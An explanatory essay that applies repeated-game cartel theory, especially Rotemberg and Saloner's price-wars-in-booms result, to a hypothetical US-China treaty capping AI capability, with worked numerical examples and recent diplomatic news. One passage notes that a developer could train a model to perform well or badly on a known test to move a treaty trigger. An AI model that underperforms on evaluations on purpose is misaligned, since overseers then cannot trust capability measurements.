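# Loosening restraint before cheating pays most: from cartel theory to AI agreements

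## How an agreement without an enforcer holds, and when it is most likely to break

The parties to a self-enforcing agreement keep it because they would lose more than they would gain by breaking it. No court enforces it. Price-fixing deals between companies work this way, since a cartel cannot sue a member for charging too little. Arms and trade agreements between great powers mostly work this way too, as would an agreement between the United States and China to limit artificial intelligence (AI).

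Suppose the two countries agree not to train AI systems above a fixed level of capability, inspectors check, and the agreement holds for some years. Then the countries approach a capability threshold, a level at which both governments expect a lead to become far more valuable or further development far more dangerous. An obvious candidate is AI that can do most of the work of designing its own successor. The agreement's text and the penalty for breaking it haven't changed, but a country would now gain much more from a secret training run past the limit, so the agreement may no longer hold.

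One way to help an agreement hold when cheating pays most is to agree in advance on a smaller restraint for that period. This loosening is part of the agreement and applies to all parties. In an AI agreement, it would be a shared advance, in which both countries move together, under inspection, to a somewhat higher capability. The idea comes from a 1980s result about cartels that cut their own price when demand is high, and a version of it appears in Plan A, a proposal for two countries to raise the ceiling on AI together.

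The opposing view is that a fixed limit is most valuable at the threshold, when the gain from cheating is largest. The limit was adopted because of that threshold, so terms that give way there fail when they are most needed. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper about a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks), offers some support for this view. It argues that such a system would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, and that the risk of losing control of the system is also highest during fast growth. If this is right, the gain from cheating is largest in the same months when jointly raising the limit is most dangerous.

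### The repeated game

Two rivals who meet only once have little reason to hold back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper from the American research institution RAND, starts from this case. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other.

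In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice each period and can react to what the other did before, so each can punish cheating. The simplest rule for doing this, which game theorists call a grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other side cheats and then never cooperate again. This punishment needs no enforcer because it only requires a party to stop cooperating.

How much that threat weighs depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period relative to the present one. Impatience lowers it. So does any doubt that there will be a next period: a government that expects to lose office, or expects the technology to settle the contest within two years, has a low discount factor however patient its officials are. The agreement holds in a given period if

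$$G \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(c - p)$$

Here $G$ is the gain from cheating, which is how much more a party earns by breaking the terms while the other keeps them than by keeping them too. The discount factor is $\delta$, $c$ is what a party earns per period while the agreement lasts, and $p$ is what it earns per period once cooperation has ended. The fraction is the sum of the weights on all future periods, $\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 + \cdots$. The right-hand side is the value of continued cooperation, and the inequality is the incentive constraint, which requires that the gain from cheating not exceed that value.

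### An example with numbers

Each period is a year, and payoffs are in arbitrary units. Each country earns 10 a year while both keep the limit and 6 a year if both race. A country that cheats while the other holds back earns 18 that year, and the other earns 1. The discount factor is 0.8, so the weights on future years add up to 4.

In an ordinary year, the gain from cheating is 18 − 10 = 8. The value of continued cooperation is 4 × (10 − 6) = 16, twice as much, so the limit holds. It would hold at any discount factor of at least two-thirds.

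In the threshold year, cheating earns 30 and everything else stays the same. The gain from cheating is now 20, which is more than 16. Each country can work this out about itself and about the other, so the limit fails.

If the agreement requires only three-quarters of the usual restraint in that year, and both the benefit of restraint and the gain from cheating shrink in proportion, each country earns 9 instead of 10 and the gain from cheating drops to 15.

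| | Gain from cheating | Value of continued cooperation | Limit holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year, full restraint | 8 | 16 | yes |
| Threshold year, full restraint | 20 | 16 | no |
| Threshold year, three-quarters restraint | 15 | 16 | yes |

The loosening costs each country 1 unit, once. Insisting on full restraint costs each of them 4 units a year from then on.

The fixed limit fails even before the threshold if both countries foresee the failure. A country that cheats the year before puts nothing at risk, since cooperation was about to end anyway. The value of continued cooperation falls to zero, so the ordinary gain of 8 from cheating is enough to break the agreement, and the same reasoning applies to the year before that. With the loosening, the value of continued cooperation one year before the threshold is 15.2, nearly what it is in normal times.

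This all assumes that the gain from cheating shrinks when both sides do more. That is easy to believe for cartels, because undercutting a low price earns less than undercutting a high one. But it might be false for AI. If two countries have both moved closer to the threshold, each may need only a short secret sprint to cross it, in which case their shared advance would have raised the gain from cheating instead of lowering it.

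The agreement also depends on how quickly cheating is detected. In the example, the injured party can respond after a year. If cheating stays hidden for two years, the cheater collects 8 twice (worth 14.4 today) and risks only 12.8, so the agreement fails even in ordinary times, with no threshold near.

A third weakness is that the other parties must still be able to punish a cheater after it cheats. If there is a one-in-four chance that the cheater's lead puts it beyond any response, its expected loss falls from 16 to 12, and the parties can no longer sustain three-quarters restraint, only 60 percent. If escape were certain, no level of restraint would hold, even a loosened one. The chance of escape depends on what advantage crossing the threshold brings. Katzke and Futerman set demanding conditions for a decisive advantage: the leap in military capability has to be very rapid, because rivals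 could match a gradual one, and it has to undermine the other side's nuclear deterrent.

Root's later models also favor competition. He adds the "wonder weapons" of an AI breakthrough, then repetition, then preemptive strikes, and by his account each addition strengthens the pull toward competition. Repetition can have this effect, despite the example above, because it only makes cooperation possible. Racing forever is also a stable way to play the repeated game, since neither side has a reason to stop if each expects the other to race. Root finds cooperation plausible once he counts the accumulating risks that both countries bear, such as misuse and loss of control.

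Katzke and Futerman go further and dispute the ranking of the payoffs. They think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint even to getting ahead, and races only if it believes the other will. In the example, this could mean cutting the cheater's payoff in the threshold year from 30 to 9, because "winning" brings a serious risk of war or of losing control. The gain from cheating is then −1, and the incentive constraint holds at any discount factor. Fear can still break the agreement, because in that year alone a country does better to race if it puts the chance of the other racing above one in six. If they are right, good inspection would solve nearly all of the problem and a loosening very little of it.

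Much therefore depends on whether governments see a lead at the threshold as a prize or a hazard. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would see it as a hazard, but they assume, without arguing for it, that states are rational and well informed about what superintelligence would bring. An agreement cannot rely on that assumption if it has to survive a government that sees a prize.

### What a loosening is not

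A loosening of the agreement looks much like a collapse in satellite images, because in both cases the data centers are busy and both countries are training larger systems than they did the year before. They differ in what the parties can expect next.

In a breach, one party exceeds the terms while the other still keeps them, and only a breach produces the payoffs of 30 and 1. In a withdrawal, a party leaves, usually after giving notice, and the terms stop binding it. Neither party is left restraining itself while the other does not, but cooperation ends. Punishment also lowers restraint for everyone, but it follows a breach and is meant to make the breach unprofitable. After a loosening, cooperation continues. Each party still has its 16 units to lose and must stay within the new terms, and the inspectors keep checking that it does.

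This is why the loosening has to be written into the agreement. A country breaches the agreement if it raises its own capability by what it considers a reasonable amount because the threshold is near, even if a better treaty would have allowed the same step.

### Three ways to time it

The parties can write a schedule for loosening the limit into the agreement, either as a single date or as a series of steps. Nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived, but AI capabilities do not advance on a schedule. A date fixed two years ahead may come too early, so that both sides take on risk for nothing, or too late, after the limit has already failed.

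The two countries can also agree to loosen the terms when an indicator reaches a set value, such as a score on a joint test or the amount of compute (the chips and data-center capacity behind an AI system) used in training runs. This comes closest to loosening at the right moment, provided the indicator is reliable. But each country knows its own systems better than the other does, and a developer who wants the change to come earlier or later can train a model to do well or badly on a known test.

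The remaining option is to write nothing down and renegotiate when the pressure comes. The negotiators then know far more than any drafter could have. But one side may already be running ahead when they bargain, and a country that asks to loosen the agreement reveals that it is close to the threshold. A less obvious drawback is that the agreement may break before the talks begin. In the example, suppose that a year before the threshold both countries give such talks an even chance of success. The value of continued cooperation is then half of 15.2, or 7.6. This is below the ordinary gain of 8, so the agreement breaks a year early.

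### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have no binding limit on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. They have a new dialogue, which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start at their Beijing summit in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, and that little further cooperation had followed.

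China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, during their trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced another round for November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

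Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought even this might be close to the most the relationship could bear. His reason, given in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, was that the United States leads but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Under the incentive constraint, such a belief matters because a country that expects to do well in a race has less to lose when cooperation ends. If the payoff from racing in the example rises from 6 to 8, the value of continued cooperation halves.

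In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange is far from a limit, but a loosening tied to an indicator would need a common measure of this kind. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor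 compliance. The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), but neither government appears to have announced since then whether it took place.

A limit has little support in either the United States or China. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue between the two countries to remain a modest exchange of technical practices and avoid arms-control-style bargaining. On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI developers, published essays urging more caution in the pace of development. Within days, Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected the idea but favored safety cooperation with the United States,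 as the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reported in *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. One of them, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals.

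## A cartel that cuts its own price when demand is high

The 1980s result about cartels comes from Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*. ("Supergame" is an older word for a repeated game.) The *American Economic Review* published the theory two years later as *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986). The two economists studied a cartel that faces years of high and low demand. They found that when demand is high enough, the members do best to agree on a price below the monopoly price, because a firm that undercuts its partners takes their customers, and in a boom there are more customers to take. This contradicted what they called the folklore of their field, that price wars break out in recessions.

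### The assumptions

In the model, $N$ identical firms sell the same product. Each unit costs the same to make however many a firm makes, so any one firm could serve the whole market. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, and firms tied at the lowest price split the market equally.

Demand varies independently from one period to the next, so a boom this year doesn't help predict demand next year. At the start of each period, every firm sees how strong demand is. The firms then set their prices simultaneously, and afterwards each sees what the others charged.

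The assumption that every firm sees demand before setting a price is stronger than it looks, because it lets the firms work out what price to charge that year without meeting. In effect, they loosen their agreement when an indicator moves, and this is as easy as it could be because no firm can falsify the indicator. Because demand is also assumed to be independent from year to year, expected future demand is the same in a boom as in a slump. The value of continued cooperation is therefore the same every year, and only the gain from cheating changes.

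If any firm cheats, all the firms sell at cost forever, a punishment known as a grim trigger. The threat is credible because once the others sell at cost, no firm can earn anything by charging a different price. It is also the harshest punishment possible when firms compete on price, since it leaves everyone with zero profit. Rotemberg and Saloner concede that an endless punishment is less convincing in an industry where firms come and go, so they use lower discount factors in their numerical examples.

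Many patterns of pricing can survive under these rules, including selling at cost in every period. Rotemberg and Saloner derive the one that earns the firms the most, but they do not predict that firms will find it.

### From the temptation to the price

Let $\pi$ be what each firm earns in a period when all of them charge the agreed price. A cheater shaves its price very slightly and sells to everyone, so it earns almost $N\pi$. Its gain from cheating is the difference, $(N-1)\pi$. Let $K$ be the punishment, meaning the future profit that the cheater loses. Profits after cheating are zero, so $K$ is simply the whole value of continued cooperation, and the incentive constraint becomes

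$$(N-1)\,\pi \le K$$

Since $K$ is constant, this caps each firm's profit at $K/(N-1)$ in every period, however strong demand is. If firms earned more than that, somebody would gain by cheating. Monopoly profit rises with demand, and the firms can charge the monopoly price as long as that profit stays under the cap. The cutoff is the level of demand at which monopoly profit reaches the cap. Above the cutoff, each firm earns exactly $K/(N-1)$.

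The firms cannot choose $K$ freely, because it consists of the same profits that it limits. Each future period will bring either the monopoly profit or the ceiling, whichever is lower, so

$$K = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\; E\!\left[\min\!\left(\pi^m,\ \frac{K}{N-1}\right)\right]$$

where $\delta$ is the discount factor, $\pi^m$ is one firm's share of the monopoly profit, and $E$ stands for the average over all levels of demand. A solution to this equation is a fixed point: put the number in on the right and the same number comes out on the left. Zero is always a solution, and it corresponds to permanent competition. There may be several others, in which case Rotemberg and Saloner take the largest.

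The equation has a positive solution only if firms are patient enough given how many there are. If the ceiling applied in every period, the equation would reduce to $N-1 = \delta/(1-\delta)$, so the discount factor has to be at least $1 - 1/N$. This minimum is 0.5 for two firms and 0.8 for five. The economist Glenn Ellison gave the same minimum in a 2022 MIT lecture for the simpler game in which demand never changes. The ceiling matters only if demand also varies enough, since otherwise sufficiently patient firms never reach it and always charge the monopoly price.

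The price falls because of the ceiling on profit. A firm's profit is its markup over cost multiplied by the number of units it sells. Stronger demand means more units sold at any given price, so above the cutoff, keeping the price unchanged would raise profit above the ceiling and some firm would cheat. The cartel therefore has to reduce the markup, and reduce it further as demand grows. If customers buy a fixed quantity whatever the price, doubling demand above the cutoff halves the markup.

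### A worked example

In this invented example, two firms have a discount factor of 0.55, so the weights on all future years add up to 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Demand is equally likely to be low or high. At the monopoly price, each firm earns 50 in a low-demand year and 150 in a high-demand year. A cheater doubles its profit by taking the other firm's half of the market, so its gain from cheating equals its agreed profit.

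Suppose the firms try to charge the monopoly price every year. Each earns 100 on average, which makes $K$ about 122. That is more than the 50 a firm gains by cheating in a low-demand year but less than the 150 it gains in a high-demand year, so the agreement fails the first time demand is high.

An obvious repair is to cap high-demand profit at 122. But the cap applies to future booms as well, so it makes the future worth less, and $K$ drops to 105. A cap of 105 brings $K$ down to 95, a cap of 95 brings it down to 89, and so on, in smaller and smaller steps. (Rotemberg and Saloner solve their own harder cases like this, starting from a large $K$ and working down.) The process settles where the cap and $K$ coincide. Writing $x$ for high-demand profit,

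$$x = \frac{0.55}{0.45}\cdot\frac{50 + x}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 78.6$$

With this cap, the agreement holds. Each firm earns about 64 in an average year, less than the 100 the firms could not sustain but more than the zero they would earn by competing.

| What the firms agree on | Gain from cheating, low demand | Gain from cheating, high demand | $K$ | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
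| Monopoly price in every year | 50 | 150 | 122.2 | no, fails in high demand |
| High-demand profit capped | 50 | 78.6 | 78.6 | yes |
| Monopoly price in low demand, competition in high | 50 | 0 | 30.6 | no, fails in low demand |
| 80 percent of monopoly profit in every year | 40 | 120 | 97.8 | no, fails in high demand |

Two textbook treatments confirm the figure. *Game Theory and Industrial Organization* (Bagwell and Wolinsky, 2002) solves a version with two firms and two levels of demand in which customers buy a fixed quantity up to some maximum price. For the numbers here, its formula gives a boom price of 0.52 of the monopoly price, which gives each firm 78.6. *Dynamic oligopoly theory*, a set of lecture notes by the Oslo economist Tore Nilssen, reaches the same result using the ratio between the two profits.

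The last row of the table shows why a permanently weaker agreement is no substitute. If the firms settle for 80 percent of the monopoly profit in both kinds of year, the gain from cheating in a boom drops to 120, but the punishment $K$ also drops, to 98. At 10 percent the figures are 15 and 12. The two shrink in proportion, so the gain stays larger and the agreement fails at every fraction above zero. The firms have to give up profit in booms and keep as much as they can in other years.

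The firms can also give up too much profit when demand is high. The agreement holds at any high-demand profit between 31.8 and 78.6, and within that range a lower profit only costs them money. Below 31.8, future profits are worth so little that $K$ falls under 50 and firms start to cheat in ordinary years.

### A price war in which nobody cheats

No firm cheats in this equilibrium, and no punishment occurs. The "price war" in the title is part of the agreement. Every member expects the lower price and charges it, and they all return to the monopoly price in the next ordinary year. After presenting the algebra in his notes, Nilssen asks, "But is this a price war?" Ellison tells his students that firms lower the price to reduce the temptation to cheat, and that collusion does not break down.

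Actual price wars occur in a related theory by Edward Green and Robert Porter, which Ellison covers in the same lecture. In that theory, firms cannot see one another's prices, so a firm that loses its customers does not know whether demand is weak or a rival has secretly undercut it. To deter cheating, the firms have to start a price war whenever sales look suspiciously low, even though in equilibrium nobody has cheated. Rotemberg and Saloner's firms avoid these wars because they can see both demand and one another's prices.

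The firms may charge more in a boom than in a slump even when they cut their price below the monopoly level, because, as Ellison points out, the monopoly price itself often rises with demand. In the example, suppose that production costs nothing and that customers buy 20 minus the price in a low-demand year and 34.6 minus the price in a high-demand year. The monopoly profits are then 50 and 150 per firm, as before, and the monopoly prices are 10 and 17.3. With a discount factor of 0.55, the firms charge 5.4 in the boom. With 0.59 they charge 10.7, which is more than the 10 they charge in the slump but well below the 17.3 they would charge if nobody could cheat. An observer who sees only prices may miss this concession.

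### All or nothing

Rotemberg and Saloner also consider a cartel that can charge only the monopoly price or the competitive price. They find this restriction appealing because the rules are simpler and less delicate. When demand rises above the cutoff, every firm knows that the monopoly price cannot last, so every firm expects competition, and that expectation is enough to cause it. The price drops straight to cost, again without any firm having cheated, and stays there until demand falls back below the cutoff and the firms return to the monopoly price.

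A fixed limit that everyone expects to lapse under pressure and revive afterwards works in much the same way. The firms lose profit in the boom, and the future is worth less to them even in ordinary periods because they expect fewer profitable years. This lowers $K$ in all periods and moves the cutoff down, so the firms cooperate at fewer levels of demand than they would if they could choose intermediate prices.

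In the example, this second cost destroys the cartel. Each firm would earn 50 in half of the years and nothing in the other half, so $K$ is 1.22 × 25, or about 30.6. The gain from cheating in a low-demand year is 50, which is more than $K$, so cooperation fails in those years as well. The two firms could have earned 64 a year by cutting their price in booms, but they earn nothing because they would accept only full cooperation or none.

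The gap between the two cartels is smaller if booms are rare. Suppose demand is high in one year out of ten. The all-or-nothing cartel now survives, with a $K$ of 55, and earns 45 in an average year. The more flexible cartel caps its boom profit at 62.7 and earns 51 in an average year. Letting the agreement lapse in an exceptional year is then only a modest loss, provided the parties can resume it afterwards.

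### How impatient the parties have to be

Loosening matters only within a band of discount factors. In the example with equally likely booms, no agreement holds below 0.5, and above 0.6 the firms can charge the monopoly price even in a boom. Nilssen shows that with two firms and two equally likely levels of demand, the top of this band stays below two-thirds however large the boom is.

The band is wider when booms are rare and large. According to Bagwell and Wolinsky's formula, the upper edge rises from 0.6 to 0.71 if high demand comes only one year in ten, and to 0.84 if boom profits are also ten times those of an ordinary year instead of three times. A boom strains the agreement because cheating is tempting now, while the future profits it puts at risk are expected to be ordinary. If high demand lasted forever, $K$ would be 183 at a discount factor of 0.55, and the monopoly price would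 hold.

Ellison's more basic complaint is that the repeated price game makes collusion look too easy. The discount factor in the game depends on the time between cheating and the response. Mobile phone companies advertise their prices, so a rival can see a cut within days, and over so short a time the discount factor is almost 1. In theory, a hundred firms could then fix prices together, which he does not think happens. He thinks the most important reason collusion is harder in practice is that firms often can't tell whether a rival has cheated. He also mentions large, infrequent orders. If a government buys a new generation of fighter jets once every fifteen years, a supplier has to wait fifteen years to punish a rival who undercut it.

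This complaint also applies to the boom result. Firms that respond to cheating within days don't need to cut their price in a boom of ordinary size. The cut is necessary only if detection is slow, the next contract is far away or the market may soon disappear.

### Rising costs and competition in quantities

Part of the argument is that a firm gains more from cheating when demand is higher. This is always true when firms compete on price at constant cost, but Rotemberg and Saloner show that it is not always true in other cases.

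Suppose first that each additional unit costs more to make than the last. A cheater no longer wants to serve the whole market, because it stops expanding when the next unit costs as much as it sells for. The ceiling on profit is no longer flat, and a firm can now also cheat by charging more than the agreed price and selling to customers whom the loyal firms turn away. Rotemberg and Saloner compute an example with five firms and a straight-line demand curve. As demand strengthens, the agreed price rises, then falls as before, and then rises again. At the highest levels of demand, a cheater is already selling as much as it wants to at the agreed price, so more customers would not increase what it earns by cheating, but they would increase what it earns by staying loyal. The temptation to cheat therefore weakens, and the firms can raise the price. Stronger demand requires the firms to loosen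 their restraint further only while a cheater has the capacity to profit from the extra customers.

The result weakens further if firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. A cheater then can't take its partners' customers, because their output stays on the market. It can only add output of its own, which lowers the price on everything it sells. The punishment is also milder, because each firm still earns some profit under ordinary competition in quantities (Cournot competition).

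Rotemberg and Saloner call their results here "somewhat weaker" and give a counterexample. Suppose demand grows so that the monopoly price stays the same and firms sell more at that price. To sell a given number of extra units, a cheater has to lower the price by as much as it would in a slump, but it now loses that amount on more existing sales. Cheating therefore pays less in the boom than in the slump, so the cartel doesn't need to loosen the agreement.

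When firms compete in quantities and demand is a straight line, the temptation to cheat still increases in a boom, but the cartel's price doesn't have to fall as far below the monopoly price as it does under price competition. If the two firms in the example above compete in quantities, with the same monopoly profits and a discount factor of 0.55, their boom price is 16.4, compared with a monopoly price of 17.3. Their boom price was 5.4 when they competed on price. In Rotemberg and Saloner's computed example, the agreed price also keeps rising with demand, and beyond the cutoff it falls only as a share of the monopoly price.

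### A lower agreed price leaves a cheater less to win

Even when high demand raises the temptation to cheat, the case for cutting the agreed price also requires that a lower price leave a cheater less to gain. Bagwell and Wolinsky give this as the intuition for the whole result. Under price competition, a lower agreed price reduces the gain because a cheater sells at just under that price.

A recurring loosening reduces both the gain from cheating and the value of continued cooperation, so it helps prevent cheating only if the gain falls faster. In the example, the gain from cheating in a boom starts at 150 and the punishment, $K$, at 122.2, which leaves a gap of 27.8. Each unit of boom profit that the firms give up lowers the gain by 1 and $K$ by 0.61, so it narrows the gap by only 0.39. The firms therefore have to give up 71.4 units to close the gap.

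Suppose instead that each unit of profit given up lowered the gain from cheating by less than 1. If it lowered the gain by less than about 0.85, no cap on boom profit would sustain the agreement. A cap low enough to remove the temptation to cheat in booms would make cooperation worth too little to stop the firms from cheating in ordinary years.

Loosening the limit could prevent cheating more easily in the AI example with a single threshold year, because the two countries loosened it only once. The years after the threshold kept their full value, so loosening worked if it reduced the gain from cheating enough.

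## Later cartel models and the record of real cartels

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms always expect average demand in the future, because demand in one year is independent of demand in the next. Real booms are often foreseen, and they may last for years or end in a slump. When firms anticipate these patterns, the value of continued cooperation changes from year to year along with the gain from cheating, and a cartel may be at greatest risk in a year other than the one with the highest demand.

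### A cycle that everyone can foresee

Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, studied firms that know in advance when demand will rise and fall over a repeating cycle. The gain from cheating is still largest in the boom, but the firms have the most trouble colluding in the recession, when a price war would cost them little future profit. The model's testable prediction is that, at the same level of demand, the price should be lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

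A small change to the earlier cartel example shows the mechanism. The two firms still have a discount factor of 0.55, and a cheater still doubles its profit, so the gain from cheating equals the agreed profit. But demand now follows a four-year cycle instead of varying at random. The firms can sustain these profits:

| Year | Monopoly profit per firm | Highest profit that holds | Value of continued cooperation |
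|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 50 | 115.6 |
| Rising | 100 | 100 | 110.2 |
| Peak | 150 | 100.2 | 100.2 |
| Falling | 100 | 91.1 | 91.1 |

Demand is the same in the rising and falling years. In the rising year the firms can charge the monopoly price, because a cheater would lose its share of the peak. In the falling year the trough comes next, so a cheater has less to lose and the firms have to accept 91.

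In this example, the peak is still the year with the biggest cut. *Country Cartels* (Bernhardt and Rastad, 2014) even summarizes Haltiwanger and Harrington's result as collusion being hardest at the peak. But the year in which the monopoly price first fails depends on the shape of the cycle. If yearly monopoly profits cycle through 50, 140, 150 and 140, and the discount factor is 0.58, the monopoly price holds at the peak and fails only in the year after it.

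An AI agreement could therefore be hardest to sustain when governments stop expecting much benefit from further cooperation, whether or not a capability threshold is near.

### Booms that last

*Collusion over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) models demand that switches at random between phases of fast and slow growth. If fast growth this year makes fast growth next year more likely, the best collusive prices may be higher in booms, the opposite of Rotemberg and Saloner's result. If fast growth tends to give way to slow growth, prices may be lower in booms, as in their model.

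An extreme case shows how much expected demand can matter. If the two firms expect demand to grow by 10 percent a year forever and their discount factor is 0.55, continued cooperation is worth 1.53 times this year's profit, so the monopoly price holds. If they expect demand to shrink by 10 percent a year instead, continued cooperation is worth only 0.98 times this year's profit, and it fails. A permanently lower price would not restore cooperation here either.

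In Bagwell and Staiger's model, Rotemberg and Saloner's result still holds for brief jumps in demand within a longer phase. Bagwell and Staiger find that collusive prices swing more widely when firms expect booms to be short and recessions long. A short boom raises the gain from cheating but adds little to future profits from colluding, while a long boom raises both.

### When a cheater runs out of capacity

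Staiger and Wolak (1992), in *Collusive Pricing with Capacity Constraints in the Presence of Demand Uncertainty*, return to random demand but assume that firms build capacity before they know how strong demand will be. In a very strong boom, customers want more at the monopoly price than all the firms can produce. A firm then gains nothing by undercutting, because it already sells all it can make.

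Cheating becomes a danger when demand is low and factories stand idle, because a cheater can use its spare capacity to take its partners' customers. If the firms have only a little spare capacity, they lower their prices together and keep their market shares. Only this joint price cut resembles a loosening, because firms with a lot of spare capacity undercut one another and their shares become unstable.

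Spare capacity also lets the other firms punish a cheater. Fabra (2006), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, finds that Haltiwanger and Harrington's prediction can reverse if capacities are small enough. Firms that can't produce much can't drive the price down very far, so even a price war is fairly profitable when demand is high. A cheater therefore has less to fear from a price war when demand is rising.

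In *Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels*, Knittel and Lepore (2006) let firms choose their own capacity. If capacity is cheap, firms build more than they need so they can threaten a harsh price war, and prices are generally higher when demand is rising. If capacity is expensive, they build little, mainly to limit what a cheater could gain, and prices are generally lower when demand is rising.

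The nearest equivalent in an AI agreement is compute. A low cap on compute would slow a secret sprint toward the threshold, but it could also slow the other side's response.

### Cheating in hard times

A government may also cheat because it is desperate. Bernhardt and Rastad model cartels of states, such as the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, that care about what their citizens get out of the revenue. An extra dollar is worth more to such a state when revenue is low, especially if it has fixed costs to cover. For two states that choose how much to produce, the gain from cheating on the monopoly output is

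$$\left(\tfrac{9}{64}\theta^2 - c\right)^{\alpha} - \left(\tfrac{1}{8}\theta^2 - c\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of demand, $c$ is the fixed cost, and a lower $\alpha$ means that a state is more averse to risk. Bernhardt and Rastad illustrate the formula with $\alpha = 1/3$ and $c = 1/9$. For those values, the gain is 0.069 when demand is 1, falls to 0.036 when demand is 1.6, and is back up to 0.044 when demand is 3. Cooperation is easiest in between. The result needs both ingredients: without fixed costs, or without aversion to risk, the gain simply rises with demand.

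A country falling behind economically might be more tempted to break an AI limit than one comfortably ahead, because it might value a secret advance more, even if neither expects a decisive lead. Loosening the limit based only on capability would not account for this temptation.

### When nobody else can see the temptation

In Rotemberg and Saloner's model all firms can see the boom, but in *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002) each firm knows its own costs and not the others'. A firm whose costs happen to be low has more to gain by undercutting. The cartel would also earn more if that firm made the sale. But if the agreement let low-cost firms charge less, a high-cost firm would be tempted to pretend its costs were low and take more of the market.

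To discourage this, the cartel has to make low prices unattractive, for example by setting them very low or by following them with an occasional price war. For patient firms, and under a common assumption about how costs vary, these measures lose more profit than they gain. If the firms treat all members alike, they do best with one rigid price, whatever their current costs. Less patient firms may need to let a low-cost member cut its price without retaliation, which Athey and colleagues call an "escape clause". If demand also varies, they may need this clause only when demand is high.

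This is a serious argument for a fixed AI limit. If only the developer knows how close it is to the threshold, a clause that loosens the limit on the developer's word encourages false claims. Tying the loosening to an indicator that both sides can check avoids this problem, as long as nobody can manipulate the indicator.

The models differ on whether booms or slumps are more dangerous to a cartel, but in all of them the danger depends on how today's gain from cheating compares with the expected value of future cooperation. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, a boom raises the gain from cheating without changing the value of future cooperation, whereas a foreseen decline lowers that value. A long expansion can raise both the gain and the value, and leave the agreement stronger.

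### A temptation that comes once

A capability threshold might both raise the immediate gain from cheating and lower the expected value of future cooperation. It may come only once, and it may end the relationship between the parties.

In the cartel with random demand, continued cooperation was worth 78.6 to each firm. Suppose that one exceptional high-demand year is coming, after which the market has a 0.4 probability of surviving and returning to normal. Otherwise it disappears for reasons outside the firms' control, and both firms earn nothing from then on. The value of continued cooperation in that year is 0.4 × 78.6, or about 31, so the most profit the firms can sustain is also about 31, compared with a monopoly profit of 150.

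Loosening still works, but only if the firms give up almost four-fifths of the monopoly profit. If they see the year coming, they have to give up some profit earlier as well. If demand is low in all the years before it, the monopoly profit in each is 50. One year ahead, the value of continued cooperation is 0.55 × (31.4 + 31.4) = 34.6, which is too little to sustain a profit of 50. Two, three, four and five years ahead, the value is 38.0, 41.8, 46.0 and 50.6. The firms therefore have to charge less than the monopoly price in each of the four years before the exceptional one.

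They do worse if they make no partial concession.

| Plan for the exceptional year | Profit in that year | Value of continued cooperation one year before | Earlier years below the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist on the monopoly price | 0, the agreement breaks | 0 | all of them |
| Suspend the agreement, resume it if the market survives | 0 | 17.3 | 12 |
| Reduce the agreed profit to 31.4 | 31.4 | 34.6 | 4 |

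In the first row, the agreement unravels back to the present, as the fixed limit did in the two-country example. Game theorists call this the last-period problem. Suspending the agreement is better, because firms that cheat still stand to lose the benefits of cooperation in later years, but it weakens cooperation in the years beforehand much more than a partial loosening does.

Loosening cannot stop the unravelling if the relationship is certain to end, because continued cooperation is then worth nothing in the last year and any agreed profit above zero tempts a firm to cheat. It also fails if the parties can't loosen far enough. If the firms could not go below half the monopoly profit in the exceptional year, they would have to sustain 75, which would require a chance of survival of about 0.95. An AI limit could have a similar floor if a large enough relaxation let both countries cross the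 threshold it was meant to protect.

The example also assumes that the firms' decisions don't affect the chance of survival, but a joint move toward dangerous AI might well do so. If loosening lowered the chance from 0.4 to 0.2, the firms could sustain only 15.7, so part of the concession would go toward offsetting a danger it had created.

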